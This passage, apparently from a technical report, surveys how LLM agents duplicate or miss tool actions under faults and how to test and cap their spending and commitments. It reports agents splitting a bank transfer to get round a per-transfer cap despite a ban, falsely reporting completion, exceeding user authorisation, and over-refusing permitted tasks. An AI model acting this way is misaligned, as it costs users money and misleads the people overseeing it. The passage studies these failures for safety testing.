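Delegation multiplies per-agent limits just as repetition multiplies per-action limits. If a coordinator lets three workers commit up to 200 euros each, all three can obey and the total can reach 600. The standard remedy is to cap the workers' combined budgets at the coordinator's budget. In Zhu and Wang's example, the initial allocation satisfied that rule, but overspending happened later.

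Copying a budget can also cause errors. Two workers that have lost contact with each other may both read that one payment remains, and both make it. Zhu and Wang's design therefore transfers the budget from one agent to another, so the coordinator's balance falls by the same amount that the worker's rises. If two workers each give a third agent a reference to the same 100 euros, the third agent has only 100 euros to spend, and the software must reject any attempt to add the two references together.

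Workers out of contact can safely spend only the money they received in advance. One worker may hold money it doesn't need while another runs out. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) applies similar accounting to tokens, the units of text that models process. Its overall cap includes usage still in progress, and an agent cannot get a new allowance by retrying, restarting or changing its name.

### An agent that split a transfer

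In the roof example, the agent broke no rule. An agent can also get around a limit on large actions by taking several small ones. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested models in a simulated bank that capped each transfer at 1,000 dollars and explicitly prohibited splitting larger transfers to avoid the cap. They gave each model the same prompts in three settings. In one it could only write text, in another its forbidden transfers went through, and in the third the bank blocked them.

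The experiment tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, both far weaker than current models. It used 50 prompts of each of five kinds, including plain requests, emergencies and transfers described as internal adjustments. Running each prompt on both models in three settings gave 1,500 cases.

With tools, Llama broke the transfer rules in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the kind of prompt, and Mistral in 0% to 76%. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, but Mistral did in up to 18% of cases. Yu and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract that both models complied perfectly without tools. The rates with tools include blocked attempts and don't separate single transfers above the cap from split ones. Yu and colleagues write that agents split transfers "in several instances" but give no count.

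In the paper's one illustrative transcript, the model was asked to move 2,000 dollars as an internal correction. Without tools, it refused and cited the limit. In the setting where forbidden transfers went through, it announced two separate transactions and sent 1,000 dollars twice. In the setting with blocking, it tried to send the full 2,000 dollars in one transfer, and the bank stopped it.

The transcript shows that a model can split a transfer without being prompted to evade the rule and despite an explicit ban. It doesn't show how often this happens, whether current models do it, or what caused the split. Yu and colleagues used identical prompts and turned off random sampling, so the two runs with tools should have begun identically, but they diverged at the first transfer, before the bank had blocked anything. Whatever the cause, each 1,000-dollar transfer was within the cap, so a per-transfer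 check would have allowed both.

### Penalties for side effects

Research on unwanted side effects predates agents built on language models. Amodei and colleagues listed the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase on the way. One proposed solution was to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent changes its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the result for each step as

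r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the actual state s is from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Their distance measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state x:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is higher the more easily the agent can get from s to x, and |S| is the number of states. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of other goals and penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue them. It counts gains as well as losses, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says this helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. Both measures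 concern what the agent itself can still do, so they could miss a fee charged to its user.

The choice of baseline determines which effects the penalty covers. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes that other people cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds, such an agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. The inaction baseline avoids this by using the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, but it can give the agent an incentive to undo its own work. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt will then put it back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive by using the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

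Suppose an agent schedules a call on Monday for Friday.

| Baseline | What Friday's state is compared with | Does the call count on Friday? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Monday, before the agent acted | Yes |
| Inaction | A Friday on which the agent had never acted | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | This Friday, without the agent's latest action | No, because the call was already due |

Krakovna and colleagues also compare predicted futures to account for delayed effects. On Monday, the software predicts what will happen if the agent does nothing more, with and without the call scheduled, and penalizes the agent for the difference. The agent receives this penalty once, on Monday, and then has no further reason to cancel the call. Flo explains in a newsletter summary of a later post by Krakovna that the stepwise baseline gives the agent no incentive to offset a harmful delayed effect once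 it is under way. In the post's example, a car has accelerated towards a red light and a pedestrian. Driving on is now the default, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty, while braking probably would.

An approval check that measures only what each step changes has the same weakness. At step 7 of the roof example, the user would owe 450 euros in fees if the agent did nothing and 300 if it signed B's quote, so signing appears to save 150 euros. The check gets the right answer only if it adds up the changes from every step. The three holds add 150 euros each and signing removes 150, which leaves a cost of 300 euros.

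### The cost of checking the whole run

Whole-run checks take time and can block work that the user wants. A 200-euro limit on total worst-case fees would stop the agent at the second hold, but some users would gladly pay 300 euros to choose among three contractors.

The monitoring disrupted legitimate work only slightly in tests with complete records. Hossain and colleagues used their monitor as a gate for two agents built on small open models. In 120 runs per agent with malicious instructions, the gate reduced harmful effects from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs, and a check typically took 24 milliseconds. When the monitor received only part of the record, however, the gate blocked whatever it couldn't assess, and the share of legitimate runs completed fell to 76.7%.

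Speed depends on how much work has to wait for each check. In Peng and Wu's test, a system that handled one transfer at a time completed about 53 per second when each took 10 milliseconds. The rate rose to 86 when only transfers from the same budget had to wait for each other. When transfers were nearly instantaneous, handling them one at a time was slightly faster.

Even without a whole-run check, agents also block legitimate work. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that share the same tools and workflow but differ in what the agent is allowed to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 avoided 99.5% of forbidden actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of permitted tasks that looked risky. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was equally safe and completed 58.7% of those permitted tasks, so an agent can be this safe without refusing as much as GPT-5.5 did.

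Ray's theory gives a reason to expect history to help. At any given rate of missed violations, the best possible check with more information blocks no more legitimate actions than the best possible check with less. Adding the run's history therefore can't worsen the achievable trade-off, although a badly designed monitor can still do worse than a simple one. The result assumes that blocking an action doesn't change what the agent tries next, which is often false for agents that look for another way to finish the task when blocked.

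A check can also ask the user instead of refusing. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. In the roof example, before placing the second hold, the software could ask whether having a choice of contractors is worth the extra fees. At that point, the user can still avoid all of those fees.

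## How to test whether actions are safely repeatable

A test for repeated actions has two stages. First, a team calls each tool without a model and records what a second identical call does. This shows which tools can produce duplicates. Then the team gives an agent the same tools, makes some of its requests fail, and counts the side effects.

### Testing a tool without an agent

The first stage compares one call with two calls from the same starting point:

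1. Set up two identical test installations of the service, and replace every outside recipient with a stand-in that records what it receives.
2. Call the tool once in the first installation, and twice with the same arguments in the second.
3. Wait until all background work has finished.
4. Compare the stored records, and then compare what the stand-ins received, including emails, notifications, payment requests and messages to other software.
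5. Repeat the comparison from other starting states.

Only the stand-in mailbox shows whether saving a calendar event twice sends the guests a second invitation. Timestamps and random identifiers differ even between two single calls, so the comparison should ignore their values. It should still count the records, because otherwise two bookings with different numbers could be counted as one. Comparing the installation that receives a single call with a third that also receives one shows which differences arise without a repeat.

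In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) applied a similar test to 128 functions in the simulated services of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark for tool use. They called each function from sampled states, repeated the successful calls and compared snapshots of the state. Forty-nine functions changed the state, and 16 of those were not idempotent. Whether a call is idempotent can depend on its arguments. For example, repeating a command to enter a named folder changed nothing, but repeating the command to go up one folder moved up another level. Kovalenko and Redchych call their results evidence of idempotence, not proof, because they did not test every state.

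A tool that accepts idempotency keys needs several more tests. Under a contract like Stripe's, repeating a charge request with the same key should leave only one charge. A service that accepts keys but ignores them fails this test. Two identical requests that arrive at the same time should also leave only one charge. Reusing the key with a different amount should produce an error and no second charge. A new key should produce a second charge, and so should the old key once the service has deleted it.

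### Restarting a sequence at every point

The precedent for this kind of test comes from server administration. In *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code*, Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues (2013) tested scripts for Chef, a program that sets up servers and periodically reruns its scripts to keep the servers in the desired state. Chef's scripts come in packages called cookbooks, each a series of tasks such as installing a program or writing a file. Each test case ran a cookbook up to a different task, then restarted it from the beginning and ran it to the end. Every case started in a fresh virtual machine, and the software recorded the machine's state before and after each task.

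Hummer and colleagues tested 298 cookbooks, counting versions separately, with 3,671 test cases. They found 263 non-idempotent tasks in 92 of the cookbooks. Hanappi (2016) later tested scripts for Puppet, a similar program, and found all the known faults in one set of scripts and new faults in a random sample.

One of Hummer and colleagues' cases shows why the restart point matters. A cookbook for the Tomcat web server had 25 tasks, and 21 of its 23 test cases passed. Task 21 made the administrator the owner of a settings file, so on a restart, task 16 failed when it tried to overwrite that file from an ordinary account. Restarting before task 21 caused no problem, and neither did restarting after task 23, because task 23 created a file that made the script skip task 16. The fault appeared only if the script stopped right after task 21 or 22, so a test that repeated only the complete script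 would have missed it.

An agent's workflow needs the same testing if its harness replays steps after a crash. But Hummer and colleagues recorded only the state of the local machine, such as its files, user accounts and open ports, so a script that emailed a customer on every run could have passed their tests. They acknowledge missing some side effects.

They also counted a task as non-idempotent if it succeeded once and then returned an error, even if the second run changed nothing. Kovalenko and Redchych count such a task as idempotent, which matches the usual definition. A team testing tools for agents should record both the state after the second run and the reply it returned, because a harmless error can still lead an agent to try something else.

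### Making an agent's requests fail

The second stage needs a fault injector, a program that interferes with selected requests on their way to the service. It should sit between the service and every layer that can retry, so that the test includes repeats by the harness and the network client. In Li's benchmark, LIMBO, the injector waits for a particular call, such as the second charge to a customer, so every model is tested with the same fault at the same point. If the agent's request is invalid, the service returns its real error and the injector waits for the next matching call.

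The table, adapted from Li, gives the main faults. The last column assumes that the agent can check the outcome through an up-to-date query.

| Fault | What the injector does | What the agent sees | How the agent can still get exactly one effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before execution | Drops the request | Timeout | Check, then resend |
| Midway | Lets the service finish half of a batch | Timeout | Check, then send only the missing items |
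| After execution, before the reply | Delivers the request and drops the reply | Timeout | Check, then move on |
| Late commit | Holds the request and delivers it later | Timeout | Resend with the original key, or wait out a known maximum delay |
| Redelivery | Delivers the request twice | Success | Send a key with the first request |

Some of the late commits should arrive after the agent gives its final report. Li's software therefore waits for every outstanding request to finish before grading a run, because otherwise it would miss any duplicate still in transit.

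*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) defines two more points at which a fault can occur, but its experiments don't cover them. In one, the client crashes after receiving the reply but before saving it, which tests whether a replay repeats the action. In the other, the fault occurs while the agent is undoing an action. For example, if a refund times out, the agent may refund the customer twice.

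Some runs should contain no fault. They show whether the agent can do the task at all and whether it duplicates actions even without a fault to prompt it. Li also includes unambiguous errors, such as a notice that the service is overloaded and has not carried out the request. An agent that refuses to retry after such a notice is too cautious.

The instructions can also affect the result. Li's end by asking that every action happen exactly once. Most users would not think to write that, so Li repeated part of the experiment without that sentence.

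Simulated services make all of these faults easy to produce, but they may behave differently from real ones. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) instead ran agents on an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, where they created real issues and files. The errors were still artificial, and Gupta chose their timing, so this design doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice.

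### Pairing worlds that look the same

For each ambiguous fault, the test should include at least two versions of the run that look identical to the agent up to the fault but differ in what happened. For example, a request to send an email might time out in both versions, with the email already sent in one and never sent in the other. The error message, the clock and the starting data must all match, because any difference could tell the agent which version it is in. Li checked for such leaks by comparing the agent's first action after the timeout. The action was the same in 87% of matched pairs, about as often as when the same version was run twice (82%).

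Testing only one kind of failure can make a bad retry policy look good. An agent that always resends does well if the tester drops only requests, because the original action never ran. An agent that never resends does well if the tester drops only replies, because the action has already run.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models 12 tasks in which the first attempt at a change returned an unclear status. When the change had taken effect, the agents completed 67 of 180 runs, almost as many as the 70 of 180 they completed with ordinary replies. When it had not, they completed only 14 of 180. In most of the runs with an unclear status, the agent neither successfully checked the outcome nor successfully retried. Failing to do either does no harm if the change has already taken effect, so testing only that case would have made the unclear status seem almost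 harmless.

Liu and colleagues' RetryBench extends the pairing to every world that fits what the model has seen. The model makes one decision, and the benchmark calculates the result in each of those worlds. This needs only one model response per decision and distinguishes a justified retry from a lucky one. But the model can't gather more evidence after deciding, so the method doesn't test how an agent investigates an unclear outcome over several steps.

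### Grading from the effect ledger

Every service in the test should write each effect to a shared ledger when it occurs, with the time, the recipient, the content and the request that caused it. The agent must not be able to read or change the ledger. Before the runs begin, the team should list the effects the task requires and decide what counts as the same effect, for example whether a reworded refund notice is a duplicate.

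For each required effect j, Li's grader counts how many times the effect occurred (xⱼ) and how many of those occurrences remained in effect at the end (ℓⱼ). The task succeeds if every ℓⱼ reaches the required number and the agent has damaged no unrelated records. Exactly-once success also requires that no xⱼ exceeds the required number.

Suppose the task is to charge a customer 80 euros once. The table compares three ways of grading the outcome.

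| What happened | Charges made | Charges standing | Final-state check | Duplicate count alone | Exactly-once success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One charge | 1 | 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Two charges, one refunded | 2 | 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| No charge | 0 | 0 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Two charges | 2 | 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the second row, a check of the final balance misses the extra charge because the customer has paid the right amount in the end. The charge may still have emptied the account for a few days or caused an overdraft fee. The third row shows why counting duplicates isn't enough, since an agent that never does anything would get a perfect score.

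Final-state checks are common, and they miss other problems too. Kovalenko and Redchych note that the leaderboard they studied gives full marks to an agent that deletes a file and recreates it. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Near-Miss* that in 8% to 17% of the runs that changed something, airline-booking agents acted without first obtaining the information the airline's policy required, even when the final state was correct.

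The grader also needs testing. Li tested it with simple scripted agents whose results were predictable. An agent that always resends should cause duplicates only when the original request takes effect. An agent that checks first should fail only on late commits, and one that reuses its key should always succeed. Gupta wrote a second grader that shared no code with the first, and their results matched on all 1,879 outcomes that could be compared. However, both graders used the same recorded data, so neither would detect an effect that was missing from it.

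### The measures

The following five measures, based on those of Li and of Sah and colleagues, are enough for most tests. Each faulted run has a matching fault-free run with the same task and starting data.

| Measure | Runs that count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate rate | An effect occurred more often than required | All faulted runs |
| Missing-effect rate | A required effect did not occur often enough | All faulted runs |
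| Exactly-once success | Every required effect occurred, and none too often | All faulted runs |
| Conditional recovery rate | The agent succeeded both with and without the fault | Pairs whose fault-free run succeeded |
| False completion rate | The agent reported completion, but an effect was missing or duplicated | Faulted runs reported as complete |

The first three rates can add up to more than 100%, because one run can duplicate an email and omit a payment. The conditional recovery rate separates failures of recovery from failures at the task itself. If Cᵢ is 1 when the fault-free run of pair i succeeds and Fᵢ is 1 when the faulted run succeeds, the rate is

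Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 fault-free runs, each paired with a run that has faults. With faults, it succeeds in 60 of those 80 pairs and in 4 of the other 20. Its overall success rate with faults is 64%, but its conditional recovery rate is 75%. A team should report both. One successful run doesn't prove that an agent can do a task reliably, and if two agents have different fault-free results, their conditional rates are based on different tasks. The conditional rate is undefined for any task the agent never completes without faults, as happened with one of Sah and colleagues' tasks.

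To measure false reports, Li requires each agent to end with a structured report that gives a status and lists any operations whose outcome is uncertain, so no one has to interpret a closing message. Li counts a report of completion as false if the task failed or a duplicate remains, so it isn't counted as false if the agent refunded an extra charge without mentioning it. The definition in the table is stricter, and a team that adopts it should give the agent a way to report repaired duplicates.

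Measuring exactly-once success can also count the right decision as a failure. When an agent rightly stops and asks for help because an email's status is uncertain, the run fails if the email never goes out. Liu and colleagues therefore record unresolved cases separately from false claims of success. In one of their comparisons, two versions of a prompt both produced no duplicates, but the model recovered safely in 39 of 40 cases with one and 22 of 40 with the other.

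### Listing what the user owes after a run

An effect ledger can show that every action happened exactly once and still miss a commitment chain. To detect one, the team also needs an inventory of every obligation still open when the run ends. Most of its fields come from the six parts of a commitment in Tang and colleagues' definition: who owes what to whom, on what condition, by when, and who can release them. The inventory should also list the action that created each obligation and the least the user would have to pay or lose to get out of it.

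Suppose a tester gives an agent the roof repair from the earlier example. The user authorises one repair contract for up to 7,000 euros and up to 200 euros in cancellation fees overall. The agent reserves time with three contractors, schedules a call with each and signs B's quote for 6,000 euros before the calls take place. It also cancels the call with B, which it no longer needs. The inventory might then look like this:

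| Creditor | What the user owes | Deadline | Exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6,000 euros once the repair is done | 30 June | 600 euros |
| A | Use the reserved day or cancel it | 10 June | 150 euros |
| C | Use the reserved day or cancel it | 12 June | 150 euros |
| A | Attend a call | 3 June | 0 |
| C | Attend a call | 4 June | 0 |

The team then compares the inventory with the authorisation, both line by line and in total. B's contract is within its limit, and neither of the other two fees exceeds 200 euros. But together those fees come to 300 euros, 100 more than the user allowed. The two calls cost nothing to cancel, but the agent should have cancelled them or told the user.

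A second comparison, between the inventory and the agent's final report, shows which obligations the agent failed to mention and which it invented. If an agent exceeds its authority but reports doing so, the user has time to act before the deadlines.

In a simulated marketplace, software can build most of the inventory of obligations. The tester writes each business's terms as rules, such as "a hold creates a fee of 150 euros unless the customer uses the day", and the simulation adds or closes an obligation whenever a rule applies. Promises in emails are harder to record because someone has to read them. Tang and colleagues built a checker that uses a language model to find promises in an agent's replies and then judges whether the agent could keep them. Its overall verdicts agreed reasonably well with human labels (kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But it examines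 one turn at a time and leaves out text the agent drafts for the user to send, where many of the user's own obligations would arise.

The test also needs versions in which an agent can fail by being too cautious, such as by refusing to make a third reservation when the user has allowed 300 euros in fees. The tester should also confirm that each task has an acceptable solution. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their limits over several steps, ran eight models four times each on its 648 tasks. For 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without crossing a limit. Another 35 tasks were completed only by runs that crossed a limit, so they may have had no acceptable solution.

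No published benchmark appears to compile such an inventory and compare it with what the user authorised, but the closest ones each cover part of the problem. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* includes a benchmark in which models list the duties an agent has left unfulfilled at the end of a run. It uses 240 runs of coding agents, half of which left nothing undone. The best existing model found 49% of the unfulfilled duties, and none produced the exact list in more than 10% of cases. These were security duties, such as deleting an unencrypted copy of a backup, rather than debts to other people. The two engineers who reviewed the runs initially agreed on the complete list only 82% of the time, so a reliable inventory of obligations may also take considerable work.

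*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's behavior with what its user allowed. Each of its 286 tasks has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of unauthorized actions. Agents took at least one of those actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The method keeps no running total of what the user owes, so it would catch the extra roof reservations only if the tester had already listed them as forbidden.

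### How many runs a test needs

A clean result from a small test leaves room for a substantial failure rate.

*Illustration 1: no duplicates in 300 runs.* Suppose an agent causes no duplicates in 300 independent runs with faults. If its true duplicate rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates this bound, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. If the 300 runs are divided equally among five types of fault, each type has only 60 runs and a bound of about 4.9%.

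Runs based on the same task are not fully independent, because an agent that handles a task well once will probably do so again. Li adjusts for this by replacing the number of runs n with an effective number

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the average number of runs per task template and ρ measures how similar the results within a template are. If the 300 runs come from 12 templates and ρ is 0.2, they are worth only about 52 independent runs, and the upper bound rises to about 5.6%. A test with no duplicates provides no estimate of ρ for duplicates, so the value has to come from other results. Adding templates usually helps more than repeating the same ones.

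Missing results weaken the conclusion further. If 3 of the 300 runs crash before the ledger is saved and the other 297 show no duplicates, the number of runs with duplicates could be anything from 0 to 3. Gupta reports similar ranges. For one model, advice on how to recover seemed to raise the success rate by about 1 percentage point, but because of missing runs, the change could have been anywhere from −4.6 to +11.1 points.

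*Illustration 2: rare faults in ordinary use.* Suppose an agent makes ten non-idempotent changes per run. Each has a 0.5% chance of an ambiguous fault, and the agent causes a duplicate in a quarter of those cases. The chance of a duplicate is then 0.005 × 0.25 = 0.00125 per change. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one duplicate in a run is

1 − (1 − 0.00125)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0124

About 124 of every 10,000 runs would contain a duplicate. In 300 ordinary runs, a team could expect only about 15 ambiguous faults and 4 duplicates, too few to compare agents or types of fault. Injecting a fault into each of those runs would give the team 300 faults to study.

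To predict the number of duplicates in ordinary use, the team also needs to know how often each fault occurs. If the duplicate rate after a fault were 1%, the upper bound from the first illustration, the same fault frequency would produce about 5 affected runs in 10,000. An agent can handle lost replies perfectly and still fail on most late commits, so the team should measure the duplicate rate separately for each type of fault and weight it by how often that fault appears in its own service logs.

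## Experiments that make tool calls fail

Between August and November 2026, several research teams published experiments in which they deliberately made agents' tool calls fail and counted the duplicated and missing effects. Their results suggest different remedies, including better models, better software around the model and better tool contracts.

Li ran the largest of these experiments, with 25,930 runs on LIMBO's six simulated services. The tasks came from 12 templates. In one, the agent had to bill two or three customers and notify the finance department. In another, it had to announce a software release on two social networks, open a ticket and send an email. In runs with a fault, the fault affected one chosen action. An agent could make up to 40 tool calls, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated operator, who looked up what had really happened and answered after 15 simulated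 minutes.

Li tested nine models from five companies and classed six as frontier models, the strongest available: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7. Two others, Microsoft's MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, were weaker. The ninth, GPT-4.1, completed only 87% of its planned runs, so Li left it out of the pooled results. The table shows the share of each model's runs in a minimal harness that had a duplicate.

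| Fault | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error, although the action succeeded | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | 56% | About 70% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

After a lost acknowledgement, the frontier models usually checked whether the request had taken effect, found that it had, and continued without resending it. This was not simply reluctance to resend, because when the request had really failed, agents completed the task 99% of the time and caused duplicates in 0.6% of runs. The server error misled weaker models more often because it looks like a definite failure. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini emailed an announcement, received the error, sent the email again without checking, and reported that it had finished.

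Checking gave little protection against late commits. In 297 runs, the agent resent the request within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of those runs ended with a duplicate. In another 123 runs, the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and all of them ended with a duplicate. Almost all of the agents that waited had started counting the documented lag at the error, without allowing for the time the request itself might take. These figures exclude any runs in which the agent waited, found the original and stopped.

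GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of the late-commit runs and Grok 4.7 in 72%. In one of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, a request to post on LinkedIn timed out and the post didn't appear in the list of posts, so the agent asked the operator instead of posting again.

When requests were redelivered, all eight models had duplicate rates of 74% or 75%. Since the agent sees no error, the outcome depends on whether the action is idempotent or whether the agent sent an idempotency key with the first request.

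Agents were no more careful with irreversible actions than with reversible ones. After an ambiguous fault, they re-sent an email or ticket comment without checking in 9.6% of runs and repeated reversible actions without checking in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Waiting for a late request

Li also tested waiting before checking, using software that intercepted any attempt to resend an unconfirmed request. The software held the new request until a set time after the original, plus the documented lag of the tool's records, then sent it only if a check still found no record of the original. Late requests always took effect after 90 seconds in one version of the test, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other.

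| Method | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Exactly-once success, variable delay | Simulated minutes per run, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Every tool accepts keys, agent decides alone | 91% | 92% | 0.9 |

With the fixed delay, waiting worked better than keys. A two-minute wait was enough for 99% success and added less than a minute to the average run. With variable delays, even an hour's wait was too short in 18% of the simulated cases, and the average run with that wait took 50 minutes. Waiting is therefore a good remedy only for a service that documents a short maximum delay.

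### Keys that services honor and keys they ignore

In LIMBO's standard contract, the tools accept keys for only two of eleven kinds of non-idempotent action. Li also tested a contract under which every non-idempotent action accepts a key, and each tool's description explains in a sentence how the key works. Under this contract, agents attached keys in 98% of runs with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The table gives the duplicate rates for four models, one of them weaker than the others. It also shows the effect of a guard, a program between the agent and the tools that checks before resending and attaches keys wherever a tool accepts them.

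| Fault | Standard contract | Standard contract with guard | Keys everywhere | Keys everywhere with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Server error after success | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The duplicates that remained after late commits came from agents that used keys inconsistently. In 432 attempts, agents retried a late request with its original key, and none of these caused a duplicate. In 56 other attempts, the first request had no key, and 68% of these caused duplicates. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both caused duplicates.

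With UndoBench, Sah and colleagues measured recovery on services that honor idempotency keys and services that ignore them. Their main experiment tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 12 workflows such as renewing a subscription and wiring money. In each of 2,880 pairs of runs, one run had no fault and the other had a lost acknowledgement. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the fault-free runs. When the fault-free run succeeded, the run with the fault also succeeded 46.7% of the time.

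That 46.7% is an average over three recovery methods. Resending a failed call up to three times achieved 42.8%, and adding an idempotency key raised this to 53.5%. The third method, which kept a local journal of the agent's attempted changes, achieved 43.9%. The journal could not show whether the service had made those changes.

The benefit of keys depended on the service. In three of the 12 workflows, the service honored keys, and agents using them recovered every time. In three others, the action was harmless to repeat, for example because the database refused to make the same change twice. In the remaining six, the service ignored the keys, and in five of these every run produced a duplicate. Because the results varied so much by workflow, the average gain of 10.7 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 24.

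Sah and colleagues then made all 12 services honor keys and tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The conditional recovery rate rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and no duplicates occurred. Most of the remaining failures happened because the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

### Tools that let agents check, and tools that don't

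Letting an agent look up past actions can make duplicates more likely if the records lag or the request is still in progress. In Li's main experiment, frontier models duplicated non-idempotent actions in 13% of runs when the tool had no lookup, 28% when the lookup was up to date, and 31% when it lagged. These rates cover the four faults in which the action takes effect but the agent receives an error, including late commits.

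Without a lookup, the agents asked the operator in 87% of runs. When they had a lookup, they usually trusted it, even though it could not show a request that was still in flight. The simulated operator could see what had happened and always answered truthfully, so the advantage of having no lookup depends on being able to ask someone with good information. A company whose support staff see only the same slow records as the agent would probably not get this benefit.

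An up-to-date lookup still helped with faults it could reveal, such as a lost acknowledgement. After that fault, agents that checked before resending caused duplicates in 0.8% of runs when the lookup was up to date and in 13.4% when it lagged. In a smaller test, removing every statement about lag from the tool descriptions raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34%.

### When the harness retries

An automatic retry can create a duplicate before the model receives any error. Li tested a common setting in which software resends a request up to three times after a timeout or server error. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, and every lost acknowledgement led to a duplicate regardless of how the model behaved.

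This harm would be easy to miss in ordinary monitoring. With automatic retries, agents made fewer tool calls and finished in less than half the simulated time. They still completed every task by a measure that ignores duplicates, so a team that tracked only speed and completion would see an improvement.

Li also compared the minimal harness with three command-line products: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Duplicate rates across the four ranged from 26% to 30%, with the minimal harness at the low end. When every tool accepted keys, GPT-5.6 Sol caused no duplicates in any of them. Token use differed much more. A run used about 153,000 tokens in Codex CLI, compared with 12,000 in the minimal harness.

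The guard raised exactly-once success from 59% to 76% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the weakest of the four models in that test, but left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77%. For GPT-6 Sol, it increased duplicates after late commits from 50% to 71%.

The guard sent the model a message saying that any identical retry would be preceded by a check. With the guard in place, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-commit runs, down from 12%, and checked and resent in 88%, up from 59%. Like the model's own check, the guard's check could not detect requests in flight. Li concludes that the model acted less cautiously because the guard promised a check. This is plausible, but Li tested the guard without that message only on two other models, where removing it made no difference.

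Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) report much larger benefits from similar software in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. Their wrapper checks whether an action took effect, resends it only if it did not, and attaches an idempotency key. They tested it with one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks (activating a customer account and recording an invoice). At the highest of three fault levels, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second.

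Their baseline was unusually weak because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking and not to use idempotency keys. The comparison therefore shows that checking is better than retrying blindly on instruction, but not that the wrapper improves on an agent that can decide for itself. When Li added the wrapper's check-before-retry step to agents that could make their own decisions, the rate of exactly-once success changed by at most three percentage points for each model.

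Mansoor and colleagues also tested checking without retries. Agents completed the task in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. They caution that a retry gives the simulator another chance to inject a fault. This test covered only one task at the middle fault level, so the difference may be noise.

Even perfect software on the agent's side would leave some duplicates. Li simulated a program that had complete information about each request, including requests still in flight, and it reached only 87% exactly-once success under the standard contract. Almost all of the remaining duplicates came from redelivery to tools that did not accept keys.

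### Faults halfway through an action

Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. Sah and colleagues compared faults at three points in four workflows that can stop halfway, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The table shows how often agents recovered, counting only cases where they had succeeded without the fault.

| Recovery method | Before the change | During the change | After the change, reply lost |
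|---|---|---|---|
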